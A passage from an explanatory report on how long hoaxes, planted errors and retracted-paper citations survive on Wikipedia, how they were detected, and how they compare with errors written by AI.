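| Magnus, 2023 | A repeat of the 2007 test | As in 2007 | "Surprisingly similar" |
| Kohs | Outlandish errors in 31 articles | More than 2 months | About half still there |

The share of errors corrected in the four tests ranges from about half to all, and the designs differ in too many ways to explain the gap with any confidence. I would not average the results into a single rate. Magnus's tests are the most useful because he published every sentence with its outcome and tried to keep the discovery of one error from exposing the rest. Half of his errors survived two days, and about half of Kohs's survived two months. If the tests were comparable, this would suggest that very few of the errors that last two days are removed over the rest of the two months.

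A serious ethical objection to all of these experiments is that they misinform readers who haven't agreed to take part and use up the time of unpaid volunteers. Longer tests do more harm. Kohs estimated that more than 100,000 people saw his claim that volcanic rock produced by the human body causes the pain of inflammation. A two-day test does much less harm, but it can't show what happens over ten years, and running a test for that long would be indefensible.

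### Citations to retracted papers

Studying retracted scientific papers avoids this problem because nobody has to plant false content. A retraction is a journal's formal, publicly dated withdrawal of a paper it has published. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched a database of retractions against the edit histories of English Wikipedia. They found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers across 900 pages.

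In 28.4% of these cases, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 845 citations (71.6%) needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the journal retracted the paper, and the other 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction. Shi and colleagues suspect that some editors worked from a PDF saved before the retraction, or copied the reference from another paper, and so never saw the notice on the journal's website. Editors who paste in references from a chatbot also skip checking the journal's website.

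The researchers measured persistence from the day a paper was both retracted and cited on the page until someone removed the citation or added a visible warning to the text of the article. They left out 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction. For the other 762, the median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. This estimate allows for the 278 citations still uncorrected when data collection ended on 24 October 2024. The longest-standing of those had been up for 6,107 days, almost 17 years.

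Citing a retracted paper doesn't always mean stating something false. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or authorship disputes, and only about half of the retractions here involved fraud or error. The definition of a correction also excludes warnings in the list of references, so some readers who looked at the footnotes would have seen a warning well before the citation counted as corrected. The 3.68-year figure therefore probably overestimates how long readers had no warning anywhere on the page.

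The timing also differs from that of hoaxes. Shi and colleagues describe quick early corrections followed by a long tail, but they estimate that 67.3% of the citations were still uncorrected after 1,000 days. If half were left at 1,344 days, corrections came about twice as fast in the last 344 days as in the first 1,000. One possible reason is that a volunteer or a program with a list of retracted papers can find an old citation as easily as a new one, without an editor having to notice a recent change.

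The median varied widely by field. It was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences (based on only 60 citations), 1,846 (about five years) in the health sciences, and 2,720 (more than seven years) in the life sciences. Medicine has one of Wikipedia's better-organized groups of volunteers, so the slow pace there is discouraging. Shi and colleagues think that rechecking sources accepted long ago may be more work than people can do by hand.

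They also estimated which features were associated with faster or slower correction, using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a still-uncorrected citation with the feature is twice as likely to be corrected in the next short interval as a similar one without it.

| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| RetractionBot had flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The paper was free to read | 1.68 |
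| The article treated the paper as disputed from the start | 1.63 |
| More attention on Twitter before the clock started* | 1.62, fading with time |
| The page belonged to more Wikipedia categories* | 1.27 |
| Other researchers had cited the paper more often* | 0.85 |

*For an increase of one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

The paywall result fits the gap in Wikipedia's sourcing rule, since an editor who can't open a paper has a harder time questioning it. A strong academic reputation seems to protect a paper even after its journal has retracted it. The number of people who had edited the page made no detectable difference. That agrees with the page-view results for hoaxes, since many people can view or edit an article without checking its footnotes.

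RetractionBot, the program with the largest ratio, compares a public list of retracted papers with Wikipedia's citations and puts a notice in the reference section when it finds a match. The bot can only flag a citation that has survived until the bot finds it, so a simple comparison would make the bot look less effective than it is. Shi and colleagues therefore split each flagged citation's history into the time before the flag and the time after. The result is still an association, since the flags weren't assigned at random, but it makes sense that a notice about a specific footnote would prompt someone to act.

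The bot's coverage has been patchy. It flagged 59% of the citations at some point while they remained uncorrected. It was also out of service for a time before The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2024) reported its return that June.

In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, who studies how Wikipedia's volunteers maintain articles, said that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers cited on the site. "Wikipedia eventually gets it right," she said, though she found the delay substantial. Shi replied that the share is low mostly because retractions are rare in science. Shi's argument is stronger on the question of survival, because the number of sound citations on other pages doesn't affect how long a bad one stays up.

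Wikipedia citations of retracted papers took a median of more than three and a half years to correct, even though they should be easy to find. A journal has announced the retraction, a database lists it, and a program can match it to the exact footnote. No journal issues a retraction notice for a paper that a language model made up, so a bot working from a list of retractions would miss it.

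## Why some hoaxes lasted for years

A hoax may last for years because it is skilfully disguised, or because it had a careless patroller and few readers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the survival times in their data don't show which explanation is right. So they compared the hoaxes that lasted with other new articles, and then tested whether people could recognize the hoaxes.

### What the successful hoaxes looked like

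The researchers compared 301 "successful" hoaxes, which passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, with equal numbers of three other kinds of article, matched by creation date. These were failed hoaxes, which editors flagged during patrol and deleted; wrongly flagged articles, which were genuine but which somebody took for hoaxes until other editors cleared them; and legitimate articles, which nobody ever flagged.

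| | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes | Wrongly flagged | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 134 | 105 | 81 | 71 |
| Average share of plain text | 71% | 92% | 81% | 58% |
| Median number of links to other Wikipedia articles | 11 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Median number of such links per 100 words | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Title already appeared in another article | 40% | 20% | About 60% | About 60% |
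| Author had registered within the past hour | 25% | 60% | 25% | 3% |

Besides plain text, an article's source contains markup, the code for links, footnotes, images and fact boxes. A typical failed hoax was almost all plain text, with no links. Successful hoaxes had nearly as many links as legitimate articles, though spread over more words. Legitimate articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes had fewer links and less markup than the successful hoaxes, so editors were probably judging articles partly by appearance. This would favour a hoaxer who had learned the markup over an honest newcomer who hadn't.

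The result for length is less certain. *Hoaxpedia* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) compared 311 hoaxes with genuine articles on similar subjects and found that the hoaxes were shorter, with a median of 1,057 words against 1,777. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Anis Elebiary and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia) found that most hoaxes were about as long as genuine articles from the same day or slightly shorter, with a few much longer. The three studies used different hoaxes and comparison groups. Kumar's successful hoaxes also had to attract readers, which a longer article may do more easily.

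The writing in a hoax offers few clues that it is false. *Hoaxpedia* found that hoaxes and genuine articles had almost the same typical sentence length and reading difficulty. In a deletion discussion, one editor said of a hoax, "I wouldn't have questioned it had I come across it organically."

Successful hoaxes were twice as likely as failed ones to have had their titles mentioned in another article before they were created. Some of these mentions are coincidences, because the researchers searched only for the words of the title. For example, an article that names the Bob Dylan song "The Times They Are a-Changin'" would count as mentioning the newspaper *The Times*. But the timing is suspicious. Among articles whose titles had been mentioned before, the first mention came less than an hour before the article was created for 24% of successful hoaxes and under 5% of legitimate articles. Anonymous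 users added 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, compared with 19% for legitimate articles.

These features explain only part of a hoax's success. Kumar and colleagues used all of them in a program to predict which hoaxes would get past patrol, and it was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much may depend on which volunteer happened to check the page, and how carefully.

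The successful group also omits most of the hoaxes that lasted. About 4% of the 21,218 hoaxes, or some 850, survived for more than a month, but only 301 of these met the five-views-a-day rule. The rule excludes little-read pages such as the Jacob Isaacson biography, so the table describes hoaxes that survived despite having readers.

### Why a realistic set of links is hard to fake

Anyone can add links to an article, so the number of links is easy to fake. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the linked articles were connected to one another. An article about a real medieval prince might link to his city, his dynasty and a rival city, and those three articles probably link to each other because their subjects are related.

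The researchers measured this with a clustering coefficient:

clustering coefficient = links that exist between the linked articles ÷ links that could exist between them

Legitimate articles tended to link to articles that were more connected to one another than those linked from successful hoaxes. The researchers measured this with a coefficient, the share of possible pairs among the linked articles that have a link between them. If an article links to ten others, there are 45 possible pairs, and if 18 of those pairs are linked, the coefficient is 18/45, or 0.4. Articles with more links tend to have lower coefficients, so the researchers compared articles with similar numbers of links.

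To fake a high coefficient, a hoaxer has to find a group of real subjects that are already connected and invent something that fits among them. An article on an imaginary creole language in California might link to articles on an island, French and creole languages, but the article on the island has little reason to mention French. The hoaxer could add the missing links, but only by editing established articles that other people may be watching.

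This feature helps identify a hoax, but it probably has little effect on how long one lasts. A patroller or reader sees the links on the page but would have to open each linked article to find out how the articles connect.

### Can people recognize a hoax by reading it?

To separate convincing hoaxes from neglected ones, Kumar and colleagues gave them all the same scrutiny. They took 64 successful hoaxes and 64 legitimate articles that closely matched them in creation date, length, markup, links, and numbers of sections, images and references. They then paired each hoax with five different legitimate articles, making 320 pairs.

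Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the two articles side by side and were asked which was the hoax. They could read the text but not search the web or follow links. Ten workers judged each pair, which gave 3,200 judgements. Every batch of three pairs included one with an obvious answer, where the genuine article was about a country, and workers who got it wrong weren't paid. The researchers discarded all judgements from workers who failed more than a quarter of these checks, which left 2,942.

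The workers were right 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A program that also used the author's editing history, earlier mentions and the network of links was right on 86% of the same pairs. When the researchers restricted it to the articles' appearance, it scored 47%, no better than chance, as expected because they had matched the two sets on appearance. The workers' small advantage over chance must therefore have come from something else, presumably the content. Almost everyone spotted "Mama Mo Yeah" and "Burger King Stunners", but only about a third of judgements were correct for "TV5 (Malaysia)" and for the invented person Tom Prescillo.

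Appearance mostly misled the workers. They tended to suspect the shorter article of a pair, although the hoax was more often the longer one. They also tended to suspect articles with sparser links and, to a lesser extent, less markup. The hardest hoaxes to recognize were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest. Workers also rejected some genuine articles. They judged the one on DXMM, a radio station in the Philippines, to be real only 31% of the time. It was very short and clumsily worded, and it had no links.

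This is good evidence, but not proof, that people use formatting as a sign of truth. The researchers didn't show the same text with and without good formatting, so the longer and better-linked hoaxes may also have been more plausible. The 66% figure probably overstates how well ordinary readers spot hoaxes, because the workers knew that one of the two articles was false and Wikipedia readers get no such warning.

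### Footnotes that nobody opens

Very few readers use footnotes to check an article. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi (2020) recorded a month of clicks on references in the English edition and found about one for every 300 page views. At that rate, a hoax with three views a day would get fewer than four clicks a year, and a footnote to a printed book gives readers nothing to click. People clicked references more often on short and low-quality pages, so a well-made hoax might get even fewer clicks.

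References make text more believable even when readers don't open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated answers that Google's AI search had written to questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding references and links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the references were valid or were broken or invented. The effect was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, and it was larger among people without a college degree.

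In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for a chatbot's answers. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

These two experiments tested ordinary users and AI answers. *An article is a construct* (2013), an opinion piece by a Wikipedia editor in The Signpost, argues that Wikipedia's editors are usually no more careful. It says they often quickly remove or tag unsourced claims, but are very unlikely to check a new reference on a subject they don't know well. The reference may be a real work that doesn't support the claim, or a work that doesn't exist.

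An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war between Portugal and the Maratha Empire in India, prompted the Signpost piece. The 4,500-word hoax spent about five years as a "good article", a label that volunteers award after a quality review. According to the piece, these reviewers rarely check sources and often don't know the subject.

A comment under the piece describes how a doubtful source can protect a hoax even after someone has recognized it. In 2005 Chen Fang, a student at an American university, wrote an article presenting himself as the mayor of a small Chinese town. Three years later the editor Minh Nguyễn learned of the hoax from an acquaintance and nominated the page for deletion, since news reports named a different mayor. The hoaxer removed the notice and cited a source behind a paywall. Nguyễn promised to look it up after finishing an internship but never did, and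 the article stayed until 2012.

### Neglect after the first days

Even a poor hoax can last if nobody with knowledge of the subject reads it. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke looked for signs of this in the edit histories of 164 hoaxes. They divided each article's life into four equal parts. For hoaxes, an average of 2% of the bursts of editing fell in the second quarter and 4% in the third, compared with 17% and 22% for similar genuine articles. Edits to hoaxes clustered when the articles were new and again near the end, which they attribute to patrol and the deletion discussion.

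This fits the idea that hoaxes last because editors neglect them, but the pattern arises partly because hoaxes are deleted soon after they are exposed. If a burst of editing exposes a hoax, that burst comes at the end of the hoax's life. Few hoaxes in the sample could therefore have had a burst of editing in the middle of their lives.

Wikipedia has too few volunteers to avoid neglecting some pages. In 2015 the English edition had 4.8 million pages and about 12,000 veteran editors, or about 400 pages each, according to the Washington Post report that IOL republished. The editors' knowledge is also uneven. The report describes them as largely young, white, Western men, and notes that when Gregory Kohs planted errors as a test, somebody corrected one about an obscure canal in New York but not those about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history. A handful of planted errors can't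 establish a pattern, though one of the longest-lived hoaxes was also about a non-Western subject, an Aboriginal god.

### Popular topics, unread hoaxes

If hoaxes last because few people read them, it may seem odd that hoaxers favour topics that are attracting attention. Elebiary and Ciampaglia found evidence that they do. They used a public list of hoaxes that had mostly gone undetected for more than a month, and had suitable traffic data for 83 of them. Since a hoax has no page views before it exists, they measured interest in its topic by the traffic to the genuine articles it linked to:

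relative change = (traffic before − traffic after) ÷ (traffic before + traffic after)

"Before" and "after" are the median traffic to those articles in the seven days before and the seven days after the hoax was created. A positive value means that traffic was higher before the hoax. The researchers then subtracted the average value for all genuine articles created on the same day, to account for ordinary changes in Wikipedia's traffic.

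The result was positive for 75 of the 83 hoaxes, with an average of 0.123. If traffic around ordinary new articles were level, that would mean about 28% more traffic in the week before a hoax than in the week after. The published confidence interval, 0.1227 to 0.1234, is much too narrow for 83 hoaxes that varied this much, but a split of 75 to 8 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some links go to very general pages, such as the one on the United States, whose traffic is a poor measure of interest in the hoax's subject.

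This is consistent with the low traffic of long-lived hoaxes, because the two findings concern different pages at different times. Many people may read about a real subject in the week before someone invents a related one, but almost none of them may ever open the new page. By the time the hoax appears, interest in the topic is typically already falling. Attention may therefore help explain when people create hoaxes, but Elebiary and Ciampaglia didn't test whether it affects how long the hoaxes last.

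### Jar'Edo Wens: two sentences and no sources

On 29 May 2005, an anonymous user with an Australian internet address added two fake gods, Jar'Edo Wens and Yohrmum, to Wikipedia's coverage of Aboriginal mythology. The names are respellings of "Jared Owens" and "your mum". Jar'Edo Wens also got his own article, which was two sentences long and cited no sources. It described him as a god of earthly knowledge and physical might who kept people from becoming too arrogant.

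An editor removed Yohrmum as "suspected old vandalism" after nearly two years, according to The Journal's *Wikipedia's longest-lived hoax has finally been outed*. The editor seems not to have checked what else Yohrmum's creator had added, which included Jar'Edo Wens. Other editors visited the Jar'Edo Wens page without doubting it. One corrected its grammar in 2006, and another noted in 2009 that it had no sources. The note stayed on the page for more than five years without anyone acting on it.

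In November 2014 an anonymous user marked the article as a possible hoax after failing to find the god in several reliable works on Aboriginal religion. More than three months passed before several editors discussed it. One pointed out that the name didn't fit Australian naming conventions. On 3 March 2015 the administrator Ira Matetsky deleted the page as a "blatant and indisputable hoax" and called its long survival an embarrassment.

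None of the features of successful hoaxes explain why this article lasted. It was short and unsourced, and its subject's name was a joke. But it was created before editors patrolled new articles, and few editors knew enough about Aboriginal religion to find the name strange. The person who finally flagged it only had to consult some books on the subject.

### Zhemao: two hundred articles with footnotes

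The Zhemao hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia were far more elaborate. An editor using that name wrote 206 articles, mostly on medieval Russia, and altered hundreds of others. The hoaxes totaled several million words, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*.

Many of the articles were about a rivalry between Moscow and Tver, two real medieval states. In Zhemao's version, they fought over a great silver mine at Kashin, a real town that had no silver mine. The article on the mine described its roughly 40,000 workers, the local soil and the refining process. Zhemao claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history, and used at least four other accounts to support her work.

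The novelist Yifan found the mine while looking for material for a book. He became suspicious because the Russian articles on the same events were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist. A footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century. Yifan also consulted Russian speakers and found that some of the cited pages and editions didn't exist, according to a VICE World News report excerpted in Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*.

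He published his findings in June 2022. By 17 June, Chinese Wikipedia's volunteers had deleted most of the invented articles and undone Zhemao's edits to others. They kept a few entries that other people had improved. They also permanently banned her accounts and reviewed nearly 300 articles she had worked on, sometimes asking outside experts for help.

It isn't clear how long the typical article lasted. Sixth Tone dates her first false edits to 2010 and her move to Russian history to 2012, but VICE dates the 206 articles from 2019. Many of them may therefore have lasted only three years, even though the deception as a whole lasted about 12.

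In an apology, Zhemao explained that she was a housewife with a high-school education. She couldn't read the scholarly articles she was using, so she put them through a translation tool and filled the gaps with her imagination. Then she wrote further articles to support the first ones. She said she had meant no harm at the start and was later reluctant to delete so much work.

AI-written errors are much more like this case than like Jar'Edo Wens. Where Zhemao lacked information, she filled in whatever seemed likely to come next, much as a language model that has never learned a person's birthday supplies a plausible date. She mixed her inventions with real people and places and wrote in a dry encyclopedic style. Some of her footnotes cited real works that had nothing to do with the claim, and others cited editions that didn't exist. Language models make both mistakes. Her pages would have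 looked carefully researched to an editor who glanced at them.

Zhemao's hoaxes are less like AI-generated falsehoods in how she defended them. She lied about her qualifications, used false accounts and kept her inventions consistent across many articles. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer usually does none of this. Her consistency made the articles more convincing, but it also meant that once Yifan had exposed one, volunteers could find the rest by following a handful of accounts. They can't find a one-off AI-written error that way.

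A single AI-written sentence in a genuine article may not need such defences. The surrounding article has proper formatting, real links and a long history, so it would look normal on most of the features that distinguish hoaxes from legitimate articles.

### Which causes have the best evidence

The best-supported explanation is that these hoaxes looked like proper articles. Successful hoaxes had much more markup and many more links than failed ones, and workers in the experiment tended to trust articles with those features. Both results have gaps, but one comes from what happened on Wikipedia and the other from a controlled test. Appearance probably matters most during patrol, when a volunteer has to judge a page quickly.

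The evidence for neglect is nearly as good, and neglect probably matters more once a hoax has passed patrol. The Jar'Edo Wens hoax lasted almost ten years with no protection other than neglect. Editors caught few of P.D. Magnus's planted errors after the first hours, which also suggests that neglect matters. The edit histories are weaker evidence than they seem because of how the sample was selected.

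The next explanation is that readers don't check citations. Piccardi's click counts and the two trust experiments are strong evidence that readers believe footnotes without opening them. But the evidence doesn't include a comparison of how long hoaxes last with and without convincing references. The closest result is Shi and colleagues' finding that editors were slower to deal with retracted papers behind a paywall. For AI-written errors, this is the most important gap in the evidence, because those errors often come with references.

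Successful hoaxes are more likely than failed ones to have planted mentions and creators with older accounts. But a hoaxer who takes that much trouble probably also writes a better article, and nobody has separated these effects. The evidence that hoaxes last longer on subjects unfamiliar to Western editors is weaker, since it rests on a few cases. The evidence for public interest in a topic is weakest, because the only study of it covers when hoaxes begin, not how long they last.

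## How long-lived hoaxes were caught

Almost everyone who opened a long-lived hoax left it alone. The people who exposed these hoaxes usually had a particular reason to examine the page. Some knew the subject, some were working through a list of faulty articles, and others had written the hoax themselves. In several cases an editor had recognized the hoax years earlier but failed to remove it.

### Subject knowledge: a fossil mammal from Panama

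In November 2005 someone created a Wikipedia article on Mustelodon, supposedly an extinct mammal, without citing any sources. An editor called Rextron became suspicious of it on 7 August 2020 and belonged to WikiProject Palaeontology, a group of volunteers who look after articles on fossils. The first fossil had supposedly come from Lago Nandarajo, "near the northern border of Panama". The group soon found that the lake doesn't exist and that Panama barely has a northern border, because the Caribbean Sea lies to its north. *The longest-running hoax*, by the Wikipedia editor Enwebb, adds that no scientific database listed the animal. The only other publication to mention it was a 2019 book on cats, which had presumably taken the name from Wikipedia.

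Anyone with a map could have discovered the lake hoax, but a specialist was more likely to check. An unfamiliar genus stands out to someone who knows the real ones, just as unfamiliar names stood out to Barnhart as he indexed the botanists in Appletons'. The novelist who exposed Zhemao's articles had also been reading closely about a single subject.

Another editor saw through Mustelodon before Rextron did. In September 2008, less than three years after the article was created, that editor proposed deleting it, correctly noting that it had no references and that peer-reviewed journals contained no evidence of the genus. But the editor used a procedure meant for uncontroversial cases, which anyone can stop by removing the notice from the page. Somebody removed it without giving a reason, and the article stayed up for almost 12 more years, about four-fifths of its life.

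The article also existed in Catalan, Spanish, Dutch and Serbian. Someone warned in a note at the foot of the Serbian version that the scientific literature had no data on the genus and that the whole page came from English Wikipedia, so the genus was questionable. This suspicion was right, but English-speaking editors were unlikely to see it there. Each language edition has its own volunteers and procedures. When Enwebb tried to alert the Spanish and Catalan editions in 2020, even finding the right place to post a message was difficult.

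Deletion wasn't automatic the second time either. An editor tagged Mustelodon for speedy deletion as a blatant hoax, but another objected, so it went to a full discussion. The discussion closed early, on 12 August, because the outcome was obvious.

### Routine maintenance: an invalid book number

The Wikipedia article on the Bicholim conflict, an invented war in India, dated from July 2007, and volunteers approved it as a "good article" that October. It was then nominated for "featured article", Wikipedia's highest grade. Different reviewers turned it down but didn't discover that its key sources were made up, according to Kolbe (2013), in *Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia*.

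In December 2012 an editor called ShelfSkewed was working through a list of articles with invalid ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books. The last digit of an ISBN depends on the others, so software can often detect an invalid number without any information about the book. In a 13-digit ISBN, the sum of the digits, with every second digit counted three times, must be a multiple of ten. A hoaxer who makes up the last digit has a nine in ten chance of getting it wrong, and the chance that three made-up ISBNs all pass is one in a thousand.

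ShelfSkewed nominated the article for deletion on 29 December, and it was deleted the same day. In its last year it had drawn 150 to 250 views a month, so thousands of people had probably read it over five years. The person who exposed it did so by questioning a faulty ISBN, and didn't need to know any Indian history or have any doubts about the war. This kind of check is easy to evade. A hoaxer can copy a real book's ISBN or cite books published before ISBNs existed.

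The publicity about Bicholim also drew attention back to an editor called Legolas2186, who had written close to 100 good articles and several featured ones. Another editor, Binksternet, had prompted checks of his sources, which showed that he tended to falsify or invent quotations and references. His featured article on the singer Madonna lost its featured status in 2012. Other editors had warned him several times in 2009 about adding unsourced information, but an administrator did not block him indefinitely until after the Bicholim story broke, when he had been inactive for almost a year.

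This case is closer to AI-generated errors than the invented war is, because the false material was in genuine articles on well-known subjects, had footnotes, and came from a contributor with an impressive record.

### Checking an unsourced page: Jacob Isaacson

The biography of Jacob Isaacson was published on 29 June 2008. It described him as an American composer, born in 1911, who devised a musical notation called Colortone and played down his connection with Fluxus, an experimental art movement. In February 2026, 17 years and 238 days later, an editor nominated the article for deletion because it had no reliable sources.

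The editor had searched Google, Google Scholar and the Internet Archive and found one mention of Isaacson, in the programme of a July 2008 event at the Flatpack Film Festival. Scott Johnston and Matthew Eaton were to perform Isaacson's final "Colortone Experiment" there. The editor first guessed that Isaacson had been a real but extremely obscure composer, and that a relative or fan had written the page.

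Other editors then pointed out inconsistencies in the biography, and the editor checked its creator's other edits. The account had edited only one other article, about the band Pram. Pram, whose members included Matt Eaton, had worked with Johnston in 2010. The editor wrote to an email address on the band's Facebook page, and Eaton replied within an hour. He had invented Isaacson for the performance, which was partly about misinformation, and he apologized for adding the character to Wikipedia.

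Editors could have deleted the article for its lack of sources alone, but proving it was a hoax took detective work and an author who was alive, easy to reach and willing to admit it. If Eaton hadn't replied, editors would probably have deleted the page as unsourced, and it might never have been added to the list of known hoaxes. The only outside evidence for Isaacson came from the hoaxer's own event, so an editor who stopped at the first search result could have taken it as support.

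### Confessions and a lucky mistake

Some hoaxes were exposed when their authors confessed, including the "Muhammad Ali rose" and, in April 2022, the "Navy Monkey", a false story about the US Naval Academy's first mascot. Milzarski (2020), in *The bizarre history of the Naval Academy’s mascot, ‘Bill the Goat’*, had told the story as fact. According to the article, Navy Secretary George Bancroft chose a monkey, his favourite animal, when the academy opened in 1845, but the choice didn't last because the logo showed a gorilla. The article still contained the story after a revision in December 2022.

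The Daily Dot published a confession by a writer who, as a teenager, had put made-up facts into the Wikipedia article on Amelia Bedelia, a character in children's books. The writer and a friend, Evan, were stoned at the time. "We were just doing it because it was funny," Evan said, though he felt bad that the claims had stayed up so long and so many people had repeated them. A Wikipedia editor promised to undo the edits.

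A confession can expose a falsehood that nobody suspects, but only if someone acts on it. The Skeptic's *Creating a Monster* (2022) is a first-person account of an experimental hoax about the Eachy, a monster said to live in Bassenthwaite Lake in northern England. The hoaxer confessed in August 2007 at a conference on cryptozoology, the search for animals whose existence is unproven. Someone then added a sentence to the Wikipedia article saying that, according to the conference, the Eachy had "no basis in genuine folklore", but another editor removed it.

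Wikipedia's sourcing rule made that removal easier to defend than it should have been. A remark at a conference isn't a published source, but a cryptozoology book published in May 2007 had an entry on the monster. An editor who followed the rule without knowing the background would have found better support for the false claim than for the true one.

The hoax about a "Zulu boat" at Tomintoul, in Scotland, ended by luck. An editor removed the text because they mistook it for something copied from another publication. Ordinary editing must remove many other falsehoods without anyone realizing they are false, for example when someone shortens a long paragraph. These removals make false content less durable, but they don't appear in any hoax statistics.

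These cases cannot show how often each route succeeds. They are known in detail because a discoverer or hoaxer wrote them up, and people are more likely to write up a clever investigation than a routine deletion.

### Software that scores articles for suspicion

Kumar and colleagues trained a program to find hoaxes without waiting for a reader to become suspicious. It used ten measurements of each article, covering its appearance, the connections among the articles it links to, earlier mentions of its title, and its creator's history on Wikipedia. The researchers had used the same four groups of measurements to compare successful hoaxes with other articles.

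The program was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from the training examples and combines their predictions. One tree might split the articles by whether the creator had registered within the past day, and then by whether any other article had mentioned the title. The training and test data were the 301 successful hoaxes from that comparison, each matched with a genuine article from the same day.

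The program classified 92% of the test articles correctly. Its better-known score, 98%, is an AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen hoax as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine article, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

The creator's editing history was one of the two most useful groups of features. On its own it worked about as well as the network measurement, and each further group improved the result by less. Most of the genuine articles were by experienced editors, which suggests that the program succeeded partly by telling new accounts from established ones. Honest newcomers also have new accounts. The researchers then tested the program on a harder comparison, closer to the decision an editor faces when a page already looks odd. When it had to separate hoaxes from 960 genuine articles that editors had wrongly suspected,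 its accuracy fell to 76% and its AUC to 86%.

### Why a 98% score can still mean mostly false alarms

Half of the articles in the main test were hoaxes. On Wikipedia, hoaxes are rare, and this greatly changes how useful the program is.

Nobody knows how many hoaxes are still up, but suppose that a million articles include 100 of them, or one in 10,000. Suppose also that the program is right 92% of the time about both hoaxes and genuine articles. It then flags 92 of the 100 hoaxes. It also flags 8% of the 999,900 genuine articles, which is 79,992. The share of flagged articles that are hoaxes is

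92 ÷ (92 + 79,992) ≈ 0.1%

An editor would have to check about 870 flagged articles to find one hoax.

The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one hoax with one genuine article at a time, so it doesn't depend on how rare hoaxes are. With an AUC of 98%, 2% of genuine articles rank above the average hoax. In a collection of a million articles, about 20,000 would be ahead of it in the queue.

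Volunteers could set a stricter threshold so that the program flags only the highest-scoring pages. Suppose it then caught half of the hoaxes and wrongly flagged one genuine article in 1,000. It would flag 50 hoaxes and about 1,000 genuine articles, so one flagged page in 21 would be a hoax. Volunteers could check that many pages, but they would miss the other 50 hoaxes. The published scores don't show whether the program can be this accurate.

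The program found some real hoaxes when Kumar and colleagues ran it on Wikipedia's entire edit history. One was a biography of Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had lasted 6 years and 11 months. Another, which described Maurice Foxell as a children's author and a knight, had lasted 1 year and 7 months. An editor deleted each article after the researchers pointed it out. This shows that software can find hoaxes that people have missed, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms the researchers had to check.

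Other researchers couldn't simply use the same data to improve on the program, because administrators had permanently deleted most of the hoaxes, and Kumar and colleagues saw them only under a non-disclosure agreement. The team released 64 hoaxes that were already public on other websites, along with 64 genuine articles, according to *Wikipedia hoaxes*, a page from Stanford's network analysis project (SNAP).

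### Looking for hoaxes in the text itself

The *Hoaxpedia* study by Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke tested whether a program could recognize a hoax from its words alone. The researchers trained several language models to tell 311 hoaxes apart from genuine articles with similar titles. They used about 2, 10 or 100 genuine articles for every hoax, so the results give some idea of how well detection works as hoaxes become rarer.

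They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are hoaxes) and recall (the share of hoaxes that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1, and a model with many false alarms or many misses scores low.

| Model and what it read | 2 genuine per hoax | 10 genuine per hoax | 100 genuine per hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
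| RoBERTa-large, whole article | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa-large, first sentence only | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa-large, all but the first sentence | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Longformer, whole article | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ALBERT-base, whole article | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The best model still performed well as the share of hoaxes fell, while the smallest became almost useless. Removing the first sentence lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.58 in the hardest mixture. The loss of about two points that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke report applies only to the easiest mixture.

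If the best model's precision and recall were both 0.79 in the hardest mixture, it would have caught about 84 of the 106 hoaxes in the test and wrongly flagged about 22 of the 9,534 genuine articles. At the same rates, in a million articles with 100 hoaxes, it would flag 79 hoaxes and about 2,300 genuine articles. About one flagged page in 31 would then be a hoax, which is far better than the one in 870 in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because the estimate depends on so few false alarms and the genuine articles in the test weren't a random sample of Wikipedia.

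The study also tested a program that used only the months in which people had edited each article. In the hardest mixture, its precision was 0.97 and its F1 was 0.80. These scores are probably too high, because exposing a hoax sets off a burst of edits. The program may have learned to recognize articles that somebody had already caught, and that burst would be missing for a hoax that is still up.

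The models that read the text have a related weakness. They learned from hoaxes that people had identified, so any kind of hoax that editors never notice would be missing from their training examples. The researchers also asked general-purpose models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, to judge articles without special training, and these did much worse than RoBERTa-large. They were small models from 2023 and 2024 without web search, so their results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

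### When no author knows that the claim is false

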